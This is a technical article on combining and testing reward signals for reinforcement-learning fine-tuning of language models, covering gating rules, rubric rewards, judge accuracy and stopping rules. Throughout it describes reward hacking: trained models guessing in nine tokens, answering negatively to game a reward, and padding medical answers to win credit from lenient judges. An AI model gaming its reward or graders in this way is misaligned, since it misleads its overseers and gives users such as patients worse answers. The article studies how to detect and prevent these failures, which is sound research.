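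*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a concave function for reward models trained on preferences. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it replaces a reward r by

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. In such a model, σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Adding these logarithms over several components gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so a response scores well only if it probably beats the reference on every component. Raising a reward from 2 below the reference to 1 below adds 0.81, but raising it from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.08. The table uses log σ(4(r − 0.5)) for each component.

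A soft minimum is a weighted average in which lower scores have larger weights. Here a score r has weight e^(−5r). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines smooth versions of the maximum and minimum for comparing policies, because gradient-based training needs smooth objectives. With this weighted average, improving a component can lower the total. If the answer that is right but hard to read became perfectly correct, its soft minimum would fall from 0.221 to 0.214. The alternative −(1/5) log Σ e^(−5r) always rises when a component does.

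Gupta and colleagues combine their whitening method with a soft minimum or with Nash welfare, an economic measure based on the product of individual utilities. Their abstract reports gains for the combination, so it is unclear how much the aggregation rule contributes.

Several of these rules become identical when every component is pass/fail. The minimum and the product both give 1 if all components pass and 0 otherwise. Transforming each component before adding them achieves nothing, because a pass/fail score still takes only two values afterwards. Li, Woo and colleagues point out that the log-sigmoid rule in this case gives the same GRPO advantages as a plain sum, and their training runs with the two rules ended in the same collapse.

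### Priority orders

A *lexicographic* order ranks responses the way a dictionary orders words. It compares them on the most important component and considers the next one only if they tie. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose results are vectors of scores compared by a fixed order. They expected this approach to be most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and a further criterion can choose among them. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended lexicographic ordering to a wide range of modern training methods. Their algorithms find the policies with the highest average on the first reward, then choose among those by the second reward, and so on. The team proved that the algorithms converge and used them to impose safety constraints.

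Without ties, the lower components have no influence. A strict order would favour making responses ten times as long to get one more correct answer in a thousand. *Thresholded* orders, the subject of *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), create ties by treating all scores above a threshold as equal. With a threshold of 0.5 for correctness, two of the three answers in the table count as equally correct, and readability decides between them. The designer sets a threshold for every component except the last.

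Pass/fail components tie often, and a weighted sum can then reproduce a strict order. For correctness, format and brevity, in that order, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because each is larger than all the later ones together. The four responses in the running example then score as follows:

- A (right, tidy, long): 6
- C (right, untidy, long): 4
- B (wrong, tidy, short): 3
- D (wrong, tidy, long): 2

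Both right answers now come first, but a short wrong answer still outranks a long wrong one. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives this difference in score full weight. A priority order can therefore still train a model to guess on hard prompts. Preventing this requires giving all wrong answers the same score.

### What all-or-nothing credit does to the incentive

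Suppose a response meets three criteria independently, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under an equally weighted sum, raising any of these probabilities by one percentage point raises the expected score by a third of a point. If a response earns credit only by meeting all three, the expected score is the product of the probabilities. Raising the probability of meeting an easy criterion by one point then adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of a point, while doing the same for the hard criterion adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 4.5 times as much.

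Requiring all three criteria to hold makes success rarer. They all hold in only 16% of responses, so 24% of groups of eight contain no success, and a group in which every response scores zero gives GRPO no training signal. If only the hard criterion had to hold, 17% of groups would contain no success. The problem grows quickly as the hard criterion becomes harder to meet. If it held in 2% of responses, 88% of groups would contain no response that met all three.

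### A gate on one trusted component

Li and colleagues propose a less demanding rule, *Trust-Anchored Gating* (TAG). One component, the *anchor*, decides whether a response gets any credit, and the others add a bonus:

f(**r**) = r_anchor × (1 + Σ λₖrₖ) / (1 + Σ λₖ),

where the sums cover the other components and the designer chooses each λₖ ≥ 0. If correctness is the anchor and λ is 1 for both format and brevity, a wrong answer scores 0. A right answer scores 1/3, plus 1/3 each for good format and brevity. In the group of four, A and C get advantages of +1.51 and +0.30, and both wrong answers get −0.90. Verma's repair of the search agent, which multiplied credit for good search habits by a function of answer quality, is a graded version of the same idea.

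Li and colleagues analyse TAG in the simplified model in which symmetric rules lead to guessing. They prove that, with correctness as the anchor, GRPO eventually drives the probability of a worked solution towards 1 from any starting policy and for any positive λ. The proof assumes that worked solutions sometimes succeed and that the two components are not fully compatible. A response that is only brief scores zero, the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive. If a whole group is wrong, every response ties and the policy does not change. Convergence can be slow. In one calculation with a success rate of 0.1, training needed more than a million updates.

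#### Choosing the anchor

A designer of a mathematics model would normally choose correctness as the anchor. For less obvious cases, Li and colleagues train a copy of the base model on each component alone for 300 steps and measure its KL divergence per token from the base model. They choose the component that produces the smallest divergence as the anchor. They reason that a shortcut, such as a nine-token guess, is usually something the base model almost never writes, so learning it moves the model far from its starting point.

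This procedure selected correctness in all eight combinations of model and add-on reward. Training on the add-ons moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness training did. However, the text used for the measurement can change which reward is selected. On the 4-billion-parameter model's new responses, brevity training had moved the model 4.18 nats per token and correctness training 1.01. On the base model's text, which contains hardly any of the new guesses, the figures were 0.15 and 0.68, so brevity would have become the anchor.

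A small movement shows that the base model already tends to produce the rewarded behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is important. A format check that the base model already passes almost every time would hardly move it, so the procedure would probably choose format over correctness, and the gate would then reward short, tidy answers that are wrong. Li and colleagues did not test such a component, but they warn that low movement does not guarantee agreement with the true objective.

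#### Results, and why the minimum failed

The table compares TAG with the minimum and with training on correctness alone, using the same models and add-on rewards as before. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| | Correctness alone | Minimum | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, 1.7B: pass@4 | 0.481 | 0.142 | 0.453 |
| Brevity, 1.7B: average tokens | 328 | 9 | 220 |
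| Brevity, 1.7B: both brief and correct | 4.3% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Brevity, 4B: pass@4 | 0.634 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
| Brevity, 4B: average tokens | 310 | 9 | 175 |
| Brevity, 4B: both brief and correct | 11.8% | 20.5% | 33.2% |
| Negative answers, 1.7B: pass@4 | 0.481 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Negative answers, 4B: pass@4 | 0.634 | 0.051 | 0.632 |

With TAG, the larger model's responses were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and pass@4 fell by about five points. The loss looks bigger for a user who sees only one answer, because single-attempt accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.8%.

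The minimum gives no credit for brevity alone, but it also gives none for a correct answer that is too long. Before training, fewer than 1% of responses were both brief and correct, so a model trained on the minimum had little to learn from except the occasional lucky guess. The 4-billion-parameter model ended up guessing in nine tokens. With TAG, the model could first earn credit for solving problems and then earn more by shortening its solutions. It finished with more responses that were both brief and correct than the model trained on the minimum, even though the minimum rewards exactly that combination.

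With the negative-answer reward, the minimum gives credit only on the roughly 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. The other problems score zero whatever the model writes, so it loses nothing by answering them negatively. The larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time. The smaller one kept solving problems but learned less than it did when rewarded for correctness alone.

TAG does not stop a model from writing short wrong answers. In the smaller model, short wrong answers rose from 7% of responses with correctness alone to 39% with TAG. The model probably cannot predict which of its solutions will be right, so it also writes less on problems that it fails. Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

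Other experiments gave mostly similar results. When the add-on rewarded fast programs, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 barely changed (0.595 against 0.593), and its programs took 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486. The 30-billion-parameter model lost 4.5 points of accuracy with the brevity reward and none with the negative-answer reward. When correctness, brevity and negative answers were all rewarded at once, the two Qwen models kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy they reached with correctness alone, whereas with a plain sum of the rewards, less than 2% of their answers were right.

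The brevity reward reduced accuracy more in the Llama models. With TAG, their accuracy fell from about 77% to 66% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. The adjustable multiplier also kept both above 60%, so the gate had little advantage over it on these models.

Li and colleagues note that TAG assumes one component is primary, that their procedure for choosing the anchor requires an extra training run for every component, and that their proof covers only two pass/fail components. They leave the case of several primary components, or none, to future work.

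### Rewards from a checklist

Medical advice, essays and conversation have no equivalent of comparing an answer with a known number. Developers increasingly train on *rubric rewards* instead. If sᵢ is 1 when the judge model finds that a response meets criterion i on the checklist, and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. A checklist may have 30 criteria, which gives a model many ways to make up for missing the one that matters.

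*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how badly this can fail. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using GRPO with a weighted sum as the reward, then measured two qualities on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, and resembles what training rewarded. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that practising physicians had agreed on and training did not use, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral.

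Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long answer. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps.

#### Grouping the criteria

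The paper's remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. A response gets credit for a group only if it meets all the criteria in it. If group k has total weight Wₖ, the reward is the sum of Wₖ over the completed groups, divided by the sum over all groups. For example, one question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident had 32 criteria. ProRubric sorted them into four groups:

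- recognising an emergency (weight 59)
- possible causes (118)
- examinations and tests (36)
- clear communication (20)

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that loses all credit for the group. For instance, a response that presents the accident as non-urgent gets no credit for recognising an emergency. Each group works like the all-or-nothing rule above, so an easy criterion adds little unless the response is likely to meet the others in its group. The reward is still a sum across groups.

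The next table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
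| Unchanged criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Unchanged criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

#### What caused the fall

The controls rule out several simpler explanations. Halving the response limit shortened responses by 42% but left appropriateness almost unchanged. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria while removing credit for formatting and duplicates did not help either. KL penalties of 0.005 and 0.01 left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9, and a penalty of 0.04 restored most of it only by keeping the model close to the starting model. A judge from another developer, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

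The training data was not the cause. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate sample responses supplied with the rubrics, appropriateness rose to 66.3. That model also scored slightly higher than ProRubric on HealthBench coverage (35.1 against 34.7). For this medical task, imitating good responses worked better than any of the reinforcement learning methods, but it reduced performance elsewhere. The 8-billion-parameter version, for example, lost 12 points on a science test.

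Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. This is good evidence that scoring criteria separately and adding the results causes part of the damage. None of the methods that helped does this. The recovery is weaker evidence for all-or-nothing credit, because partial credit worked about as well, and so did asking the judge to read the unchanged checklist and give one overall score. The paper does not claim that strict gates are better.

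Other results in the study suggest that the rubrics were also missing a criterion. Adding one that required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. ProRubric with the same addition reached 43.1. The researchers leave the criterion out of their method because it is nearly the same as what the physician criteria measure, but that reason doesn't apply to a designer who has noticed the gap and wants to fill it.

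The judging was also part of the problem. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of verdicts on physician criteria. After training with the weighted sum, that share rose to between 44% and 46%. The model had evidently learned to write answers that judges from one family accept too readily.

Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed 17 points below the base model's. Longer answers still score higher because completing another group earns credit, and responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5 under the weighted sum and to 45.8 under ProRubric. However, the base model's appropriateness is an imperfect target because its cautious answers omit most of what the detailed criteria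 require.

#### Where the weighted sum did less harm

The study also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the four domains, it scored answers to 200 prompts in each on four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and answering the main request first. It also showed two judges pairs of answers without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the base model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

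| Domain | Change in appropriateness: weighted sum | Change in appropriateness: ProRubric | Base preferred: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base preferred: GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

Writing improved on every measure, but the paper does not establish why. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. Most of the drop in appropriateness in dialogue came from the repetition criterion.

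The judges disagreed almost completely about science. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. On answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, it rated the trained model as avoiding needless material at most 1% of the time, against 35% to 42% for the base model. It apparently gave more weight to completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. So whether training made the science answers worse depends on whether a reader values completeness or focus more.

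The judges also disagreed about ProRubric in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated ProRubric's answers above the base model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna rated the base model's higher in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agree with those of physicians nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's measure). Its scores are therefore reasonable evidence but cannot settle a disagreement of this size.

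Grouping unchanged criteria helped less in science, where it recovered about 3 points and ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, and the paper suggests that a judge has trouble checking several at once unless someone rewrites them as a coherent whole.

### When a gate is the wrong choice

A gate makes little sense when each component is valuable on its own. A literature review that covers nine of ten relevant methods is still useful, and a rule that gives it no credit because the tenth is missing ignores most of what the designer wants to reward. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions in which breadth is a goal, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. Using a gate also means choosing which component takes priority, and the team may not have agreed on that. If they cannot agree whether accuracy or readability matters more in a translation, making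 one of them the anchor means the other cannot affect the score of any response that fails the gate.

The component used as a gate has to be measured accurately, because one wrong verdict can remove all of a response's credit. If a judge makes independent errors on 5% of criteria, a perfect response passes a group of eight criteria only 66% of the time, and a group of 30 only 21%. Smaller groups limit this damage. During training, wrongly passing a bad response is more dangerous than wrongly failing a good one. A wrong answer that passes the correctness check earns the anchor's credit and every bonus, so training strongly pushes the model to produce more like it.

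A designer should also check how the gate scores an acceptable fallback. If a reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, a safe refusal scores zero, the same as a harmful answer, so training does not favour the refusal. TAG with safety as the anchor and λ = 1 gives a harmful answer 0, a refusal 0.5 and a safe, helpful answer 1.

A model learns little from a gated reward if it rarely passes the gate. If 2% of its responses are correct, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct response and so give it nothing to learn from. This is safer than a weighted sum, which would reward short guesses in those groups, but training may stall. In the ProRubric study, when all the criteria in each checklist had to hold together, about two thirds of the sampled groups had identical rewards for every response. In the 2% example, generating 64 responses per problem instead of eight would cut the share of groups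 without a correct response from 85% to 27%, but generation would take eight times as much compute. Starting with easier problems takes less compute, but it helps only if the model can later apply what it learned to the hard ones.

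## Testing an objective before training and deciding when to stop

Weighted sums, constraints and gates can all fail, and the failure may appear only after hundreds of training steps. A team can find many faults sooner, starting with a test that needs only the reward and a few hundred existing answers.

### Editing answers to see what the reward pays for

The team takes answers the base model has written, edits them in ways an optimiser might, and scores both versions. If an edit makes an answer worse without lowering its score, the model may well learn to make the same edit during training.

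Suppose the mathematics model has given a long, correct answer in the required format, and the team replaces it with a short, wrong guess in the same format. With equal weights, both versions score 2 out of 3. With Trust-Anchored Gating, correctness as the anchor and both bonus weights at 1, the score falls from 0.67 to 0. The team can therefore see, before any training, that equal weights let the model trade correctness for brevity, the trade that ruined the brevity runs of Li, Woo and colleagues.

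*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
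| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that loses its key advice and gains the name of a disease scores about six points higher, if the two effects are additive. A harmless paraphrase gains about one point, so differences of that size mean little. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric also penalised the needless test. But even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points for missing the key advice. A team that saw this result could give the key advice its own gate before training.

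The test takes only 2,100 verdicts on whole answers to grade 300 originals and six edits of each, compared with more than 150,000 in one of the study's training runs. However, it covers only the edits that somebody thinks of, and it does not reliably predict how much harm training will do. The next table compares the rewards under the weighted sum with the later change in appropriateness in each domain.

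| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested substance | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

The objective rewarded both edits most in medicine, which also had the largest loss. But it rewarded both edits least in science, which had the second-largest loss, and it gave a high reward for added material in writing, which improved. A bad test result is therefore a reason to repair the objective, but a good result does not show that the objective is safe.

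A team can test a proposed criterion in the same way. ProRubric did this with its extra criterion about staying in scope and suiting the person asking. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 82%, and inserting a mildly inappropriate recommendation raised it to 81%. Deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%, about the same as paraphrasing (56%). The criterion therefore discourages padding and unsuitable advice, but does little to discourage leaving out the most important advice.

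### Checking the judge

A sound rubric can still produce a bad reward if the judge applies it wrongly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each candidate graded a base model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and the panel's majority verdict on each criterion served as the standard.

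| Judge | Wrongly credits: medicine / science | Wrongly rejects: medicine / science | Agrees: medicine / science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% / 5.5% | 3.2% / 2.4% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% / 19.8% | 6.8% / 4.4% | 82.9% / 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% / 31.0% | 1.0% / 1.5% | 61.9% / 67.5% |

The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number, because a policy can learn to earn credit for criteria it hasn't met. Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors are credits given wrongly. The table's percentages are shares of all verdicts, not just those where the panel rejected the criterion, so the chance that a judge credits a criterion the panel rejects is higher than the percentage shown.

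Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, so it was as good as the panel by this measure. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. That gap looks smaller than the one in the table, but the two measures are not directly comparable. The strong judge may agree with the panel partly because strong models make similar judgements.

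Agreement on ordinary answers can also hide a more basic fault, in which an answer scores highly on a criterion despite entirely lacking the required information or action. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this *vacuous credit*. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives full credit.

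The share of the reward that comes from vacuous credit is

v = Σ wₖmₖeₖ / P,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, mₖ is 1 if the judge credits it, eₖ is 1 if the required content is completely absent, and P is the total credit available.

Fan and Yoon tested how often this happens using 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the relevant criterion but leave the general statements. As a control, it made another version that kept the required content but not the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the responses without the required content, and to 93.1% of the controls. GPT-5.4-mini gave credit to 69.8% and 95.0%. A judge that responded to the content would have credited nearly all the controls and almost none of the other versions. The result depends on GPT-5.5 having removed everything relevant, so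 a team that runs this test should read a sample of the edited responses.

One vacuous award can reverse what GRPO learns from a response. Suppose four responses score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.3 of the first score comes from a vacuous award. The first response gets an advantage of +1.73. Without that award, it scores 0.4 and its advantage is −1.73. Fan and Yoon found that in training runs with either judge, the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models declined overall.

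Rewording a criterion can help, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon also have the judge give three separate scores for each criterion, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and they use the lowest. When they removed this scoring and a related check on unsupported claims, performance fell by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another, though they ran each configuration only once.

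The same test works on a program that checks mathematics. The team can delete the final answer, list several possible answers, or write the right number in another form, and see whether the program still gives the right verdict. The team should repeat any test of a judge on answers from later in training, because a policy can learn to write answers that its judge wrongly accepts.

### What a weak judge does to training

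Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in medicine and in science, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel graded the model's answers to the same 300 test prompts.

They wanted to know how much of the newly earned credit was false. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge accepts it at this checkpoint but did not at the last one. The *exploitation rate* is

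(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound because a criterion counts in the numerator only if every panel member rejects it.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The training reward rose steeply under the weak judge, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off.

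The rate can rise even if the model isn't finding more ways to mislead the judge. When real improvement slows, the model earns fewer new genuine credits, so the false ones make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. The cause of the rise matters little for deciding when to stop, since further training brings few real gains in either case.

On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the score of the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model lost about a fifth of its gain but still scored well above the base model. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then changed little.

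Using larger models did not reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but a similar share of the credit they gained was false.

Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 false credits and sorted them into three kinds:

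- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts an answer that has only some of them.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim or a reason that the answer never gives.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or an answer on the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. Clearer criteria should therefore help with either judge, and a team can write them by splitting compound requirements, asking for explicit statements and naming the exact claim. Language models classified the false credits and took the panel's verdicts as correct, so the classification describes disagreements with the panel rather than proven mistakes.

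### When the rubric leaves something out

Training with a better judge can still degrade qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers to 500 prompts from the base model and from the medical model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

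| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors and unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

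However, the judges without the rubric were not neutral. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness also counted false claims, so a longer answer could score lower even if the proportion of false claims was unchanged. This may have happened here, because as answers to the same prompt satisfied more presence criteria during training, they tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), while the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). Somebody has to choose whether to judge answers by the number or the proportion of false claims, and a patient may reasonably care about the number.

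The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and its answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. In the ProRubric experiments, grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The weighted sum therefore contributed to the damage, as did the omitted qualities.

A team can use a short trial run to look for qualities that the rubric omits. The team shows judges pairs of answers, one from before the trial and one from after, without the rubric, and asks which is better and why. For 500 pairs, three judges and both orders of presentation, this takes 3,000 comparisons. If the judges repeatedly mention a quality that the rubric lacks, the team can add a criterion for it and rerun the edit test.

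People should check some of the same pairs, because model judges can disagree almost completely, as they did about science answers in the ProRubric study. Their accuracy also varies with the kind of answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another on emergency referrals (0.65 for both), but less well on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Model judges are good enough to track changes frequently and cheaply, but experts should settle disputed cases and check a fresh sample whenever the style of the answers changes.

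### What to measure during training

Once training starts, the team should log every component separately and keep at least one measure out of the objective. This *held-out measure* should come from a different judge or procedure, use prompts outside the training set, and play no part in setting the weights.

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues had the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the same held-out answers every 20 steps. In medicine, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

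The warning sign is that one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. A large gap alone proves little, since one judge may always score more generously, and a constant difference cannot make the curves move in opposite directions. A judge whose errors depend on the style of the answers could still mislead the team. If it penalises length, for example, its scores might fall as answers get longer even if they are no worse. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined individual criteria and found that their late, overtrained answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

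The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per answer but graded far fewer answers. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge graded about 53,000 answers between checkpoints, while each of the three panel members graded 300. At 20 times the price per answer, one stronger judge would add about a ninth to the cost of judging, and all three panel members would add about a third.

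Checks should start early. In the ProRubric study, most of the fall in appropriateness occurred within 50 steps, so a team that first checked the model at step 100 would have missed the best checkpoint. Checks should also continue until training ends, because Li and colleagues' largest model matched correctness-only training for most of its run before it collapsed.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

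Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The same model then calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average of

(log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with the rubric).

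The gap is normally negative. If the average log-probability is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, the answers it would give with it. When the gap stops rising, the model is no longer getting closer to those answers.

Those answers make a good target if the model follows the rubric well when it can see it. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, whereas the model's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because any two curves that rise early in training will be correlated. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, since the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run,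 while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

The signal also worked for the larger policies. Across the three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These losses are small, so precise timing made little difference in these runs.

The gap cannot reveal a quality that the rubric omits. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving until near the end, yet the panel preferred the base model when judging without the rubric. The gap is also poorly suited to the mathematics example. A model can follow an instruction to be brief or to use a format, but an instruction to be correct does not give it the answer, so the gap would mostly track the easy components.

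### A stopping rule for the mathematics model

The table uses invented numbers to show how the curves might look in a run that weights correctness, format and brevity equally. The held-out measure is the share of 300 new problems for which a judge not used in training finds both a right answer and valid working.

| Step | Correct | Format | Brief | Total reward | Held-out measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
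| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1.98 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 2.16 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 0.38 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 2.36 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.38 | 0.21 |

Before training, the team might decide to stop once the held-out measure has been at least 0.05 below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, and then return to the best checkpoint. The margin allows for noise. With 300 problems and a score of 0.45, the standard error is about 0.03, so the drop from 0.45 to 0.44 at step 150 is too small to distinguish from noise. The measure is 0.07 below its best at step 200 and 0.15 below at step 250, so the team stops at step 250 and goes back to step 100.

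The same rule applied to correctness would stop the run only at step 300, because the model keeps giving right answers for a while after its working starts to deteriorate. Total reward never gives a reason to stop, because it can keep rising as long as the easy components, format and brevity, gain more than correctness loses. Between steps 250 and 300, correctness falls by 0.07, while format and brevity together rise by 0.09.

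Steps 100 and 150 score too closely on the held-out measure to tell which is better. The team could reasonably choose step 150, where more answers are correct and more are brief. It should then test its choice on fresh problems, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

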